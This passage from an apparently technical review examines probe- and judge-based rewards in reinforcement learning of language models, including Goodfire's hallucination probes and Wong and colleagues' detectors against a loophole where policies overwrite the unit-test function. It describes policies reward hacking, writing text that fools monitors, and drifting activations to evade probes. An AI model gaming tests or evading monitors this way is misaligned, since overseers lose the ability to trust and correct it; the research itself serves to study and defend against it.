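*Beyond Correctness* (Ye, Yu and colleagues, 2025) introduces a filter that avoids this. The filter uses a process reward model to rank correct and incorrect answers separately, then keeps as close to equal numbers of each as possible. It keeps the correct answers with the best-rated reasoning, because a verifier also rewards lucky guesses. In a sample from one mathematics model, a language model judged 26% of the correct answers to contain flawed reasoning. Ranking all the answers together gave the worst results of the filters compared, apparently because it removed too many wrong answers.

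A control filter that discarded answers at random did only slightly better than ordinary GRPO, so most of the benefit came from the process reward model's scores. The Countdown report has no such control, so part of its small gain could come from the selection procedure itself.

Its clearest result was a drop in the average number of answers per output, from 1.83 to 0.91, which Yeung and Ramaswamy interpret as the policy learning to commit early. But an average below one means that at least 9% of outputs contained no complete answer. They also report in the appendix that, in some of their other experiments, the training software stopped every solution after its first answer. If this run used the same software, the probe could not have selected solutions with fewer answers, and the drop must have another cause.

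### The baseline that remained untested

The report's sixth use keeps the verifier's reward and subtracts a baseline computed from the probe's scores. For each solution, the baseline is the average probe score of the other solutions to the same problem, so subtracting it does not change the average update.

Yeung and Ramaswamy wrote the code for this but never ran the comparison, so only the mathematical argument supports its safety. There is also little reason to expect an improvement, because the verifier already supplies the exact results of those other solutions, and an almost perfect probe would produce nearly the same baseline.

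### Access or a true reward?

The report ranks the uses by gradient access and calls the sole-reward runs "full" access. But RLOO never differentiates the probe, so the runs differ in how much the score influenced training. They provide no evidence about whether differentiating through the probe would be worse.

| Use | Probe's effect on training | Verifier in the reward? | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
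| Choosing among 16 answers | None | No training | +12.1 points |
| Steering before probe training | None | No training | No consistent effect |
| Sole reward, verifier-trained start | Sets the whole reward | No | −31 points |
| Sole reward, fine-tuned start | Sets the whole reward | No | −22 points |
| Probe times verifier | Scales the reward | Yes | +2.8 points, not significant |
| Best four of eight | Selects the rollouts | Yes | +1.5 points, not significant |
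| Baseline | None on average | Yes | Not tested |

The two designs that kept the verifier avoided collapse, and the two runs without it failed. The probe had less influence only when there was also a true reward, so it is impossible to tell from these experiments which of the two protected the policy. Accuracy also did not improve steadily as the probe's influence fell. Multiplication produced a larger gain than selection even though it gives the probe a more direct effect on the reward, but neither gain was reliable.

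Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026) provide some evidence for the true reward in *VeriGate*. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics policy in two ways, using the same process reward model. In one, the only reward was the product of the process reward model's step scores. In the other, the verifier set the reward unless it rejected every answer in the group, in which case the process reward model set it.

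| Reward | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier only | 71.1% | 39.8% | 15.1% |
| Process reward model only | 31.2% | 14.2% | 3.6% |
| Process reward model only when all answers fail | 71.0% | 39.6% | 25.3% |

Adding the verifier prevented the collapse. It also reduced the process reward model's influence, so this comparison does not fully separate the two explanations. But the process reward model still had considerable influence, because it could determine the update for every prompt that produced no correct answer. With ordinary GRPO on the MATH training problems, 46% of prompts produced no correct answer before training, and 40% still produced none after one pass through the data.

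A true reward is not always necessary, at least for a while. With a seven-billion-parameter policy, Agrawal and colleagues got 92.0% on GSM8K and 61.0% on MATH-500 using the process reward model alone, less than a point below their scores with the verifier. Cheng and colleagues did slightly better with process rewards alone than with a verifier, until the policy began to exploit the process rewards.

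A true reward is not always enough either. Ye and colleagues kept the verifier in every run and changed only how they used the process reward model. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks.

| Starting model | Verifier only | Process score added | Filter on correct answers | Filter on both groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math, 1.5B | 37.2% | 35.3% | 40.2% | 39.6% |
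| Qwen2.5-Math, 7B | 49.9% | 47.3% | 50.6% | 51.7% |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 23.6% | 15.7% | 25.4% | 22.7% |

Adding the process score lowered accuracy on all three models. The policy wrote longer and more repetitive solutions, which raised the average score of their steps. The reward was the verifier's score, 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, plus 0.8 times the average process score. If process scores lie between 0 and 1, every correct answer received a higher reward than any wrong one. The policy could still gain by giving up some accuracy, because raising the average process score by 0.5 adds 0.4 to the expected reward, the same as raising accuracy by 20 percentage points.

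These results support part of Yeung and Ramaswamy's claim. With the same verifier, using a predictor to select rollouts usually worked better than adding its output to the reward. Neither method took gradients through the process reward model, so the difference lies in how the policy can exploit the predictor's errors.

One more Countdown run would separate the effect of limited access to the probe from that of the true reward. It would repeat the best-four-of-eight experiment with the probe in the same role but without the verifier, making each of the four kept solutions more likely by the same amount and ignoring the others. If limited access protects the policy, accuracy should hold up over 100 updates. If the verifier protects it, accuracy should fall as it did when the probe was the only reward.

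The second outcome seems more likely. Reinforcing the top four equally is the same as giving them a reward of 1 and the others 0, so the policy is still rewarded for writing whatever the probe ranks highest. This pressure would persist even as scores approached 1, because four of the eight solutions always rank above the rest. The opposite run would keep the verifier's reward and also differentiate through the probe, which would be the first test of the part of the claim about gradients. Both runs would need several repetitions and a copy of the model that stays fixed throughout training.

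## Hallucination probes read on a frozen copy of the model

When the Countdown probe's score was the only reward, accuracy collapsed within 100 updates. In *Features as Rewards* (February 2026), Goodfire made probe scores the main part of the reward in a longer run, and the policy improved. The probes detected hallucinations, false statements that a language model presents as fact. They ran on a frozen copy of the model instead of the policy being trained.

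### Training the probes

The policy was Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open language model from Google with 12 billion parameters. Goodfire had it answer about 21,000 prompts that call for long, detailed answers on subjects such as law, medicine and history. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a more capable Google model, extracted the factual claims from about 77,000 of the answers and checked them with web searches. It found support for 65% of the nearly five million claims and labeled 23% false. For the rest, it had too little information or gave two different verdicts. The average answer contained about 65 claims, 15 of them labeled false.

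The team then told Gemma that a grader had flagged one of these false claims in a student's answer, and asked it to keep, correct or retract the claim. Gemini graded the results. Only 15% of Gemma's corrections fixed the error, but 69% of its retractions withdrew the right part of the claim. A retraction only has to mark a particular statement as unreliable, without supplying the true fact that a correction requires.

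Goodfire used these labels to train four probes on Gemma's activations:

- The localisation probe marks which words belong to the same claim.
- The classification probe estimates the probability that a claim is false. Its held-out AUROC was 0.94.
- The correction probe estimates the probability that Gemini would accept a correction.
- The retraction probe does the same for a retraction.

All four probes are small attention networks, which can combine information from many tokens. This makes them more flexible than the Countdown probe, which computed one weighted sum at one position.

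### From probe scores to a reward

Each training step works as follows, with "revision" standing for the policy's response to a flagged claim:

1. The policy writes an answer. The localisation and classification probes flag every claim with at least a 70% estimated probability of being false.
2. The policy writes 32 revisions of a flagged claim.
3. The frozen copy of Gemma, prompted as a judge, checks whether each revision is readable, specific and of the type the policy intended.
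4. The correction or retraction probe scores the revisions that pass.
5. A policy-gradient method compares the 32 rewards and updates the policy.

An unreadable revision earns −0.2, and one that is vague or keeps the original claim earns 0. Otherwise, a correction earns its probe score, limited to the range from 0.1 to 0.95, or to at most 0.65 if it fails a stricter test of specificity. The judge's checks in effect multiply the probe score by 0 or 1, as the verifier did in the Countdown experiment. Unlike that verifier, the judge is a language model, so the policy might learn to exploit its errors.

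Retractions earn less because they are easier. The training program subtracts a penalty λ from the probe score, applies the same limits, and multiplies the result by 0.65. With a score of 0.9 and λ = 0.2, the reward is 0.7 × 0.65 = 0.455. The penalty starts at zero and changes after each step according to

λ ← λ + 0.2 (r̂ − 0.4),

where r̂ is the current share of retractions among the valid revisions. Whenever retractions exceed 40%, the penalty grows.

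Goodfire's results show the effect of this rule. The table gives the share of correctly flagged false claims that the policy fixed or properly retracted, averaged over three runs.

| Update | Fixed | Properly retracted |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 13% |
| 60 | 3% | 50% |
| 96 | 10% | 21% |
| 360 | 17% | 36% |

The policy first learned to retract almost everything, then shifted towards corrections, probably because the penalty had grown. By update 60 it dealt with 53% of the flagged false claims, the same share as at the end, so later training mostly replaced retractions with corrections. Training on the probe scores alone might have produced a policy that retracted any claim it was asked about.

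### What the 58% includes

Goodfire's headline result is a 58% fall in hallucinations. This figure describes the whole system, in which the probes keep running after training. They flag doubtful claims while the policy writes, the policy produces 32 revisions of each, and the probes help choose the one to insert into the answer. The published counts show how the total builds up:

| Stage | False claims per answer | Contribution to the fall |
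|---|---|---|
| Original model | 17.5 | – |
| Trained policy without revisions in its text | 15.8 | 10 points |
| Trained policy with revisions in its text | 9.6 | 35 points |
| After counting the false claims that revisions resolve | 7.4 | 13 points |

Someone who used the trained policy without the probes would get only the first ten points of improvement. Training never rewarded the policy for initially writing fewer false claims, so those ten points are a side effect of learning to revise.

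The largest part of the reduction comes from how inserted revisions affect the text that follows. If an answer withdraws a wrong date, later sentences are less likely to build on it, and the policy seems to become more careful generally. It also makes slightly fewer claims, about 59 per answer instead of 64. Much of this effect needs no training. According to Goodfire's announcement, the original model already achieves a 24.9% reduction this way when the probes prompt it to revise.

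Comparing different models inside the same system gives a better estimate of what reinforcement learning added:

| Model inside the full system | Fall in hallucinations |
|---|---|
| Original model, one revision per claim | 31% |
| After supervised training on the reward probes' data | 39% |
| After reinforcement learning, one revision per claim | 57% |
| After reinforcement learning, best of 32 revisions | 58% |

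Applying Goodfire's formula to its published counts gives the 31% and 57%. Reinforcement learning therefore accounted for somewhat less than half of the total, and choosing among 32 revisions added only one or two points. In the team's single evaluation run, the supervised model wrote as many false claims as the original.

The team also checked whether the policy had lowered its error count without becoming more accurate. Without inserted revisions, the trained policy made almost exactly as many claims per answer as the original. Gemini rated the two about equal in overall quality, preferring the trained policy's answers 50.9% of the time. Scores on ten standard benchmarks changed by at most two percentage points. The largest drop was on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 69.2% to 67.2%.

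Training also taught the policy to give up true statements. The classification probe wrongly flagged about one true claim per answer. The original model kept 37% of these claims unchanged, but the trained policy kept almost none, because keeping a claim earned nothing while any correction that passed the judge's checks earned at least 0.1. The two reward probes had also been trained only on false claims, so their training data contained no case in which a revision spoiled a true statement. This behaviour is a small example of reward hacking, though the 58% already subtracts the damage.

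In about 3% of answers, an incorrect revision disrupted the rest of the text. For example, when asked about *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States*, a real court case, the policy at one point wrote that it knew of no such case. It then kept discussing the case and repeatedly retracting what it had just written.

Gemini both labelled the probes' training data and evaluated the final policy, using the same prompts and tools. If Gemini consistently marks a certain kind of wrong correction as right, the probes will learn to reward it, the policy will learn to write it, and the evaluation will count it as a success. The gold reward model in Gao and colleagues' experiments had the same limitation. Goodfire's staff checked more than 500 examples by hand. This makes a large error of this kind less likely, but it would not reliably catch a rare one.

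### The cost comparison

The probes' main advantage is their low cost. Using Gemini with web search to reward every revision would require 32,768 searches per update. At $35 per thousand searches, 300 updates would cost $344,064. Goodfire's reward system ran for 12.43 hours on 128 processors at $2.40 an hour each, which cost about $3,818, roughly one-ninetieth as much. Goodfire's announcement gives a lower figure of about $2,500 for some 360 updates, so these are rough estimates.

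The comparison leaves out the cost of training the reward probes, which required Gemini to grade about 660,000 revisions. At one search per revision, the grading would cost about $23,000. Including that cost would reduce the saving over a single run of 300 updates from ninetyfold to about thirteenfold. The probes can be reused, so the saving grows with every further run.

### What the frozen copy does

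Reading the probes on a frozen copy keeps drift in the policy's activations from changing the scores. Goodfire's announcement gives a different reason: the copy keeps the gradient from flowing through the probes, so that the policy learns to write better text instead of producing activations that fool them. But policy-gradient training would not differentiate the probes anyway. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from Goodfire, draws the same distinction.

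Freezing also matters for monitoring. A developer may want to run the same probes on the finished policy, and nothing in the reward has encouraged that policy to change its activations. Goodfire tested this by choosing the best of 32 revisions in two ways, once with the reward probes on the original model and once with them on the trained policy:

| Activations used to choose the revision | Fixed | Properly retracted |
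|---|---|---|
| Original model | 22.7% | 32.7% |
| Trained policy | 22.9% | 32.4% |

The near-identical results are encouraging, but the test could not have revealed much deterioration. A single revision, chosen without a probe, properly handled 52% of the flagged claims, compared with 55% for the best of 32, so even a useless probe would have lowered the combined rate by only a few points.

The classification probe gives firmer evidence, although its score was never part of the reward. It detected 62% of the false claims when run on the original model and 61% on the trained policy, with about the same number of false alarms.

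The experiment does not test Goodfire's conclusion that changing the model's behaviour was far easier than changing its representations, because the rewards came from the frozen copy and the policy was not rewarded for altering its own activations. A fair test would train a second policy with the probes running on the live model.

Fel and colleagues came closer to such a test in a different setting, training a language model to give less harmful answers. They subtracted the average activation for harmless text from the average for harmful text and used the resulting direction as a probe on a frozen copy of the model. Training with this probe gave less harmful answers, at the same level of usefulness, than training with probes updated throughout the run, and probes worked better on the final policy. The two approaches also used different types of probe, so the comparison does not isolate the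 effect of the frozen copy.

The experiments also support the earlier argument about differentiation. The original probe usually stayed reliable when no gradient passed through its score and became much less reliable when one did. In most cases, a new linear probe trained on the altered model could detect the concept again.

A new linear probe can fail if the information remains only in nonlinear combinations of activations. Suppose two activations are each +1 or −1, with the same sign for harmful text and opposite signs for harmless text. If both signs are equally common, each activation averages zero for either kind of text, so no weighted sum can tell the two apart. But the product of the activations is always +1 for harmful text and −1 for harmless text. Fel and colleagues found such cases in image classifiers, where a probe that used products of activations recovered information that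 linear probes had lost.

A frozen copy does not protect against text that misleads the probe. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) found that policies penalised by a probe first learned to write text that the probe misjudged even on the original model's activations.

### A model's own judgement as the reward

Probes on the model's activations provided a better reward than the model's written ratings. For each flagged claim, Goodfire sampled 256 revisions from the original Gemma and selected one, either with the probes or by having Gemma rate its own revisions from 1 to 10. The revisions selected with the probes properly addressed 34% of the flagged false claims, compared with 22% for those selected with Gemma's ratings and 17% for a single revision. In an earlier version of the project, a policy trained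 on Gemma's written ratings hallucinated more than it had before training.

Goodfire suggests several reasons why a model can represent an error internally and still fail to report it. The model may not reliably distinguish prompts that call for facts from prompts that call for fiction, since people ask for both. Its earlier training may have rewarded confident answers. The part of the network that detects a doubtful fact may have little influence on the part that produces the words.

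Another possible reward is the model's confidence in each word, and here freezing the scorer did harm. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, introduced a method called Intuitor, which trains a policy on mathematics problems without correct answers or a verifier. Its reward measures how far the model's next-token probabilities are from being equal. With V possible tokens and a probability p_j for token j, the confidence at one position is

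−(1/V) Σ log(V p_j),

and the reward is the average over the answer. With four possible tokens, equal probabilities give a confidence of 0. Probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give 0.43, while 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give 2.08.

Zhao and colleagues compared a live scorer, which used the current policy's probabilities, with a frozen scorer, which used the original model's. After about 100 updates with the frozen scorer, the policy began adding another problem, already solved, to the end of its answers. This raised its average confidence, presumably because the added text was easy to predict. The answers grew much longer and accuracy collapsed. Training remained stable with the live scorer. Zhao and colleagues attributed this stability to the reward changing together with the policy.

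When the scorer is fixed, any exploit the policy finds keeps earning reward. In Goodfire's system, adding a solved problem to the output would have earned little reward, because the probes scored one short revision for one purpose and a judge checked that the revision was specific. Intuitor's reward did not penalise irrelevant text.

Confidence does not stay a safe reward for long, even when the scorer is updated along with the policy. *No Free Lunch* (2025) tested several rewards based on a model's certainty. They improved mathematical reasoning early in training, sometimes as much as a verifier's reward did, but performance later fell below its starting level. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) rewarded agreement among the policy's own answers and also found that performance improved early, then suddenly collapsed. A policy that always gives the same wrong answer has perfect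 agreement among its answers, and updating the scorer does not correct the error.

### Other rewards built from internal features

A probe can also remove an unwanted influence from a reward that comes from elsewhere. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, another paper from Goodfire, replace the reward r with

r′ = r − λ s,

where s is a probe's score for a trait that the developer does not want to teach. Suppose raters tend to prefer cheerful answers, and this adds 0.5 to the reward of every cheerful one. With a KL coefficient of 0.5, the best policy would multiply the odds of a cheerful answer by e, or about 2.7, all else being equal. Subtracting 0.5 whenever the probe detects cheerfulness removes this factor. Subtracting more would teach the policy to avoid cheerfulness even where it is appropriate.

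Bhalla and colleagues relate this to methods that act at other stages of training. Activation steering adds the trait to the model's activations during training, so the policy has less need to learn it. Inoculation prompting asks for the trait in a prompt that the developer later removes. Data filtering deletes the examples or words that would teach the trait.

To compare these methods, they altered 5% of the training prompts for an eight-billion-parameter Llama model so that the preferred answers showed a trait such as cheerfulness, formality or overconfidence. All four methods reduced the trait, though by different amounts. Filtering individual words was less reliable for traits that affect a whole answer. The preferred and rejected answers came from a fixed dataset, so the policy could not test new text against the probe. This makes the experiment a milder test than Goodfire's reinforcement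 learning.

An internal feature can also be a poor reward because it has little to do with success. *When Internal Feedback Goodharts* reports this for a robot controller based on a diffusion model. The experimenters used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Some of these features varied with the task and its stage, and in a small pilot they were associated with the outcome. Choosing action sequences by these features produced much higher feature scores than choosing at random, but did not make the robot more successful. The features were a poor measure of good actions even though the policy had not learned to exploit them, since the experiment involved no training. Goodfire's reward probes, by contrast, were trained directly on grades of the behaviour they were meant to reward.

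### Who has tested the method

Goodfire has a commercial interest in these results. According to Booth's TIME article *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior*, the company raised $150 million in February 2026 at a valuation of $1.25 billion. It publishes its research but rents its interpretability tools to other AI companies. Both the 58% reduction and the ninetyfold saving appear in Goodfire's *Understand and debug your AI model*, which advertises its Silico training platform.

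Goodfire later reproduced the hallucination training in Silico. This suggests that the result does not depend on one version of the code, but a company's reproduction of its own work is not an independent replication. The paper is easier to check because it includes results for each run, the exact reward rules and several failures.

The size of the models is another limitation. According to Booth, Goodfire had tested its broader approach only on models about one three-hundredth the size of the most advanced systems. Fel expects larger models to represent concepts more cleanly, which would make probes more accurate. But a larger policy may also be better at finding text that the probes misclassify.

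### Why these probes held up

Goodfire's policy and the Countdown policy both began with many acceptable outputs to reinforce. Gemma's retractions were already right 69% of the time, and the Countdown policy solved more than half of its problems. The more important difference is how each policy could raise its score. Solving more arithmetic problems was hard for the small Countdown model, but it could also raise its score easily by adding phrases such as "this works".

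To retract a claim, the policy has to name the doubtful statement and withdraw it, which is mostly a matter of wording. The easy change is therefore nearly the same as the desired one, and a probe that responds to the wording of a good retraction will often reward a good retraction. Corrections are closer to the Countdown problems because they require knowledge the policy may lack. After training, the policy still fixed only 17% of the flagged false claims.

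The rest of the reward probably helped as well. The judge rejected unreadable or vague revisions, and raising a probe score above 0.95 brought no further reward. The KL coefficient was 0.02, twenty times the one in the Countdown runs, although the team replaced the reference model with the current policy every 192 updates. Goodfire did not remove these safeguards one at a time, so it is unknown how much each of them, or the frozen copy, contributed.

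The policy learned from almost 12 million revisions over 360 updates, whereas the Countdown policy and Intuitor's frozen scorer both failed within about 100 updates, so a short run cannot explain the success. But the share of fixed claims was still rising when training ended, and Goodfire acknowledges that further optimisation might still lead the policy to evade the probes.

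## Penalising or discarding solutions flagged as cheating

Goodfire's probes supplied most of the reward, but a developer can also use a predictor to correct a flawed reward from another source. The predictor then acts as a detector that estimates whether a rollout got its reward by cheating. The developer either lowers the reward of a flagged rollout (a penalty) or leaves that rollout out of the update (screening). Cheating that the detector misses still receives the flawed reward, so training reinforces it.

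### A programming task with a loophole

Wong and colleagues tested both methods on a programming task, first in a December 2025 study and then in a larger paper in November 2026. The policy was Qwen3-4B, an open language model with four billion parameters. It wrote Python solutions to medium and hard problems from LeetCode, a website of programming exercises. A solution earned 0.5 points if it compiled and 3 more if it passed every unit test.

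The prompt gave the name of the function that would run the tests. If the model's code defined a function with the same name, that function replaced the real tests, so a wrong solution could still earn 3.5 points. The prompt did not suggest this, and before training the model did it or tried to in only 0.09% of answers. With 256 rollouts per update, that is about one answer every four updates, which is often enough for GRPO to reinforce it.

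The researchers counted an answer as a hack if it passed the model's own tests but failed the real ones. If an answer overwrote the tests but was also correct, or overwrote them and still failed, they counted it as an attempt instead, and this distinction mattered for screening.

### The first results

The December study trained each policy for 200 updates and ran every set-up with three random seeds, which changed the order of the problems. Without a detector, the policy discovered the loophole after 80 to 100 updates. The final policy hacked 79% of the test problems, and in another 14% it overwrote the tests even though its solution was correct.

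The study's probe was a logistic regression trained on answers from policies that had already learned to hack. Penalising the answers it flagged kept hacking at 0% in all three runs, although the probe classified only 80% of rollouts correctly. A simulated detector with 90% accuracy did worse. The policy learned to hack in one of three runs, and the average hacking rate was 15%.

Each run with the probe penalty produced at most three hacks among 51,200 rollouts, so the probe's 80% accuracy depended almost entirely on honest answers, about a fifth of which it flagged by mistake. The figure doesn't show what share of hacks the probe would have caught.

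Screening was less reliable. The policy learned to hack in one of the three screening runs that used the probe and in two of the three that used a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, as a judge. Across all the detectors, the hacking rate rose above 20% in four screening runs but only one penalty run. However, at the same detector accuracy, policies trained with screening solved 2.3 percentage points more problems, probably because mistakenly penalising an honest answer discourages good code, while screening it out only leaves it unused.

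### Why screening leaves related behaviour untouched

Discarding every solution that cheats does not always prevent reward hacking. In the November paper, Wong and colleagues used exact labels to discard every hack, but hacking still took over in four of ten runs.

A group of four answers to one problem illustrates the cause. The penalty here is 3 points, and the baseline is the group's average.

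| Answer | Reward before the penalty | Advantage with screening | Advantage with a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, overwrites the tests (a hack) | 3.5 | left out | −1.5 |
| Correct, overwrites the tests | 3.5 | +1 | +1.5 |
| Correct, leaves the tests alone | 3.5 | +1 | +1.5 |
| Wrong, leaves the tests alone | 0.5 | −2 | −1.5 |

With screening, the remaining answer that overwrites the tests has an advantage of +1, while the two that leave the tests alone average −0.5. Training therefore favours overwriting, even though the update included no hacks. With the penalty, both kinds of answer have an average advantage of zero.

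Once the policy overwrites routinely, it also does so on problems it cannot solve, and those answers are hacks. Screening discards them, so the policy never receives a lower reward for them. A detector that flagged every attempt to overwrite would avoid this problem but would also discard some correct solutions.

Heavy screening also leaves less data for each update. In one December run, the probe eventually flagged more than half of the rollouts, which gave the few hacks it missed more influence over the policy.

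### Larger experiments with less specialised detectors

The November paper used ten seeds and trained for 400 updates on the programming task. Its standard detectors had less information about the loophole. The probe, a small attention network, learned from examples of deception, flattery and deliberate underperformance in unrelated tasks. The judge, a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters, received each answer with a general description of reward hacking that did not mention this loophole. Every flagged answer lost 3 points.

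In most runs with these penalties, the policy still learned to hack, and the final policies solved far fewer problems than policies trained without the loophole. Policies trained with the judge ended slightly better than before training, while those trained with the probe ended slightly worse.

Wong and colleagues also simulated detectors by taking the exact labels and reversing some at random. Simulated detectors with 70% and 90% accuracy prevented hacking and preserved performance as well as or better than real detectors of the same or higher accuracy.

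### Random errors and predictable errors

The paper explains the results for the simulated detectors by comparing the average reward for a hack with that for an honest attempt. A 90% accurate detector misses one hack in ten. A missed hack earns 3.5 and a caught one earns 0.5, so the average is

0.1 × 3.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.8.

At about the time hacking usually took over, honest attempts succeeded around 35% of the time. If the detector wrongly penalises a tenth of them, their average reward is

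0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25.

Honest solutions earn more reward than cheating, so the policy still has an incentive to solve problems. The table extends this calculation to the other detectors. The rates for the real detectors come from a separate set of answers to LeetCode problems. Wong and colleagues trained the specialised probe on hacks that exploit this loophole.

| Detector | Hacks caught | False alarms | Reward for a hack | Reward for an honest attempt |
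|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, 90% accurate | 90% | 10% | 0.80 | 1.25 |
| Simulated, 70% accurate | 70% | 30% | 1.40 | 0.65 |
| Judge | 67% | 3.5% | 1.48 | 1.45 |
| General deception probe | 51% | 10% | 1.97 | 1.26 |
| Specialised probe | 92% | about 6% | 0.74 | 1.38 |

The deception probe missed so many hacks that hacking earned more reward than solving the task honestly, even before the policy had learned anything about the probe's weaknesses. Under the judge, hacking and honest solutions initially earned about the same reward, while under the 70% simulated detector hacking clearly earned more. Yet the simulated detector did at least as well in training, so the judge must have become less accurate during the runs.

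A policy can learn to exploit a detector's errors if they follow a pattern. Suppose a detector catches 90% of hacks and misses only those written in one particular style. Hacks in that style earn a reward of 3.5, and all others earn 0.5. Training then makes that style more common, until the detector eventually catches almost no hacks. If the detector instead misses 10% of hacks at random, every style earns 0.8 on average, so the policy gains nothing by changing style.

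The judge's accuracy fell by 43% over three of the runs. Hacks that the judge missed were more likely to come with explanations, or with details that made the replaced tests look ordinary. Each of these features correlated only very weakly with the judge's mistakes, so no single one explains the decline.

Using a different judge afterwards would not have solved the problem, because three other language models that the policy had never trained against also lost 30% to 34% of their accuracy on the same runs. More capable judges did better when Wong and colleagues used them throughout training, but accuracy before training did not predict which would do best. GLM 5.1 and the Qwen judge both began with about 85% accuracy, but policies trained with GLM 5.1 solved 19.4% of the test problems, compared with 12.7% for those trained with the Qwen judge. Reasoning before giving a verdict helped the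 Qwen judge but hurt GLM 5.1.

### Why the two studies disagree

The two studies used the same model and loophole, but differed in several other ways:

| | December 2025 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Random seeds | 3 | 10 |
| Updates | 200 | 400 |
| Probe's training data | Hacks of this and similar loopholes | Deception in unrelated tasks |
| Type of probe | Logistic regression | Small attention network |
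| Judge | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Qwen3 235B |
| Result of the probe penalty | No hacking | Most runs learned to hack |

The probe's training data probably matters most. In the November paper, Wong and colleagues trained the specialised probe on answers from three earlier runs that had learned to hack. When they repeated those runs with a penalty based on this probe, none learned to hack. The probe also suppressed hacking in runs with seven new seeds. The December result therefore seems to come more from having examples of the exact cheat than from luck.

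The number of updates is a less convincing explanation, since the specialised probe worked for all 400. However, Wong and colleagues tested that probe only on somewhat easier problems, where hacking is also less likely. A developer who already has many examples of a cheat could fix the loophole instead, so the test of the general detector is closer to the situation in which developers would most need one.

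### Easier problems

On a problem the policy never solves, an honest attempt gets an average reward of 0.2 under the 90% detector, while a hack still gets 0.8. The two rewards are equal at a success rate of 20%, which was the policy's starting rate on the standard training problems. GRPO compares answers to the same problem, so it can reinforce hacking on hard problems even when honest attempts get more reward on average across problems.

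Wong and colleagues tested how problem difficulty affects hacking, using three sets of 992 problems. On the hardest set, every run without a detector learned to hack. On the easiest set, where the policy initially solved 49% of problems, 60% of runs learned to hack, and hacking began about 70 updates later on average. Doubling the length of training on the easiest set hardly changed the results, so easier problems did more than delay hacking.

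Wu and Tang (2026), in *When Reward Hacking Rebounds*, studied the cause more directly. They adapted the December set-up to two other small models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B. Both models first tried to replace the tests but wrote checks that their own solutions failed, then went back to solving the problems, and finally returned to cheating, this time with tests that always passed.

Wu and Tang limited how many correct answers could contribute to each update. On the same problems, successful hacking began sooner when the limit was lower. This is good evidence that a shortage of reward for correct answers drives the policy to exploit the loophole. With easier problems and no limit, Phi-4-mini never returned to hacking, but Llama-3.2-3B, which solved fewer of those problems, did.

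### Drift under a score-only penalty

Wong and colleagues ran the probe on both the original model and the live policy to separate the effect of misleading text from the effect of changes in the policy's activations. Representation drift is the probe's score on the live policy minus its score on the original model for the same answer. A negative value means the live policy's activations make a hack look more innocent than the original model's do.

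Under the penalty from the general deception probe, drift averaged −0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1. In every run, the policy first learned to hack by writing text that the probe misjudged, and the drift appeared only after hacking had become common. Withholding the probe's gradient from training did not keep the probe accurate.

The drift was concentrated near layer 22 of 36, the layer the probe used. There was some drift at layer 18, none at layer 9, and a slight drift in the opposite direction at layers 27 and 35. In runs that used the probe for screening, some policies also learned to hack, but their activations did not drift. The penalty therefore seems to have contributed to the drift. However, a score-only update does not directly favour such a change, and its cause remains in dispute.

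Drift can also occur without any hacking. In one run, a very sensitive probe at first flagged about 60% of the rollouts, all of them honest. Its score gradually fell until it flagged almost nothing, which made it more accurate on the policy's answers. But when Wong and colleagues tested the probe on hacks from other runs, its detection rate had fallen from 89% to 48%. A developer who looked only at the policy's answers would not have noticed this drop.

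The specialised probe had a similar hidden weakness. It did not drift on the three seeds that supplied its training data, but it drifted by an average of −0.32 on new seeds, even though it suppressed hacking there. The absence of hacking in the December study therefore does not guarantee that its probe still worked at the end.

### How strongly to apply a detector

Wong and colleagues compared penalty strengths by dividing the average penalty by the average task reward, both measured over the first 20 updates. On problems with a 20% success rate, the task reward averages 1.1. If the detector flags 10% of the answers and each loses 3 points, the ratio is 0.3 / 1.1, or about 0.27. If it flags 40%, the ratio is about 1.09, so the average penalty is larger than the average task reward.

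Larger ratios went with less hacking, with a correlation of −0.65. For probes, they also went with more drift, but this correlation was weak, at −0.24. The comparison varied three settings:

- The weight of the penalty was half, equal to or twice the reward for a correct solution.
- The threshold for flagging an answer determined how many hacks the detector caught and how many honest answers it flagged.
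- The form was a fixed penalty, a penalty proportional to the detector's score, or screening.

A half-weight penalty did not prevent hacking because a hack that loses 1.5 points still earns 2, more than the 1.55 an honest attempt averages at a 35% success rate. Even with a perfect detector, cheating would earn more on average, so the policy does not need to evade detection.

The strongest penalties caused a different failure. When the penalty was proportional to the probe's score and had double weight, 40% of runs stopped producing useful solutions. When nearly every answer in a group loses points, a worthless answer that the probe scores low can have the highest reward, and training makes such answers more common. Drift in these runs averaged −0.62, the largest in the paper.

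Setting the threshold involves a similar trade-off. The deception probe caught 51% of hacks at its usual threshold and 88% at a lower one, but at the lower threshold it also flagged 40% of honest answers. Screening with a probe avoided drift altogether but did not prevent hacking through misleading text. Screening with a judge did not help.

### Improved designs on two other tasks

The researchers applied these lessons to two other tasks. In one, the policy answered patients' medical questions, half of which included a wrong suggestion from the patient. The policy earned 1 point for agreeing with a physician's answer and 0.5 for agreeing with the patient's wrong suggestion. In the other, the policy wrote short biographies for a reward that gave double weight to the number of factual claims, so it could raise its reward by inventing facts.

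The improved designs lowered the threshold and replaced some of the hardest problems with easier ones. They also used a more capable judge or, for the probe, screening instead of a penalty. The table gives the reduction in hacking compared with training without a detector.

| Task and detector | Ordinary penalty | Improved design |
|---|---|---|
| Medical answers, probe | None | 22.4 points |
| Medical answers, judge | Some | 23.2 points |
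| Biographies, probe | None | 9 points |
| Biographies, judge | None | 86.2 points |

On the medical task, both designs reduced hacking to the level seen in training without the loophole, with little or no loss of performance. The probe did this even though it flagged 48% of honest answers in a separate test.

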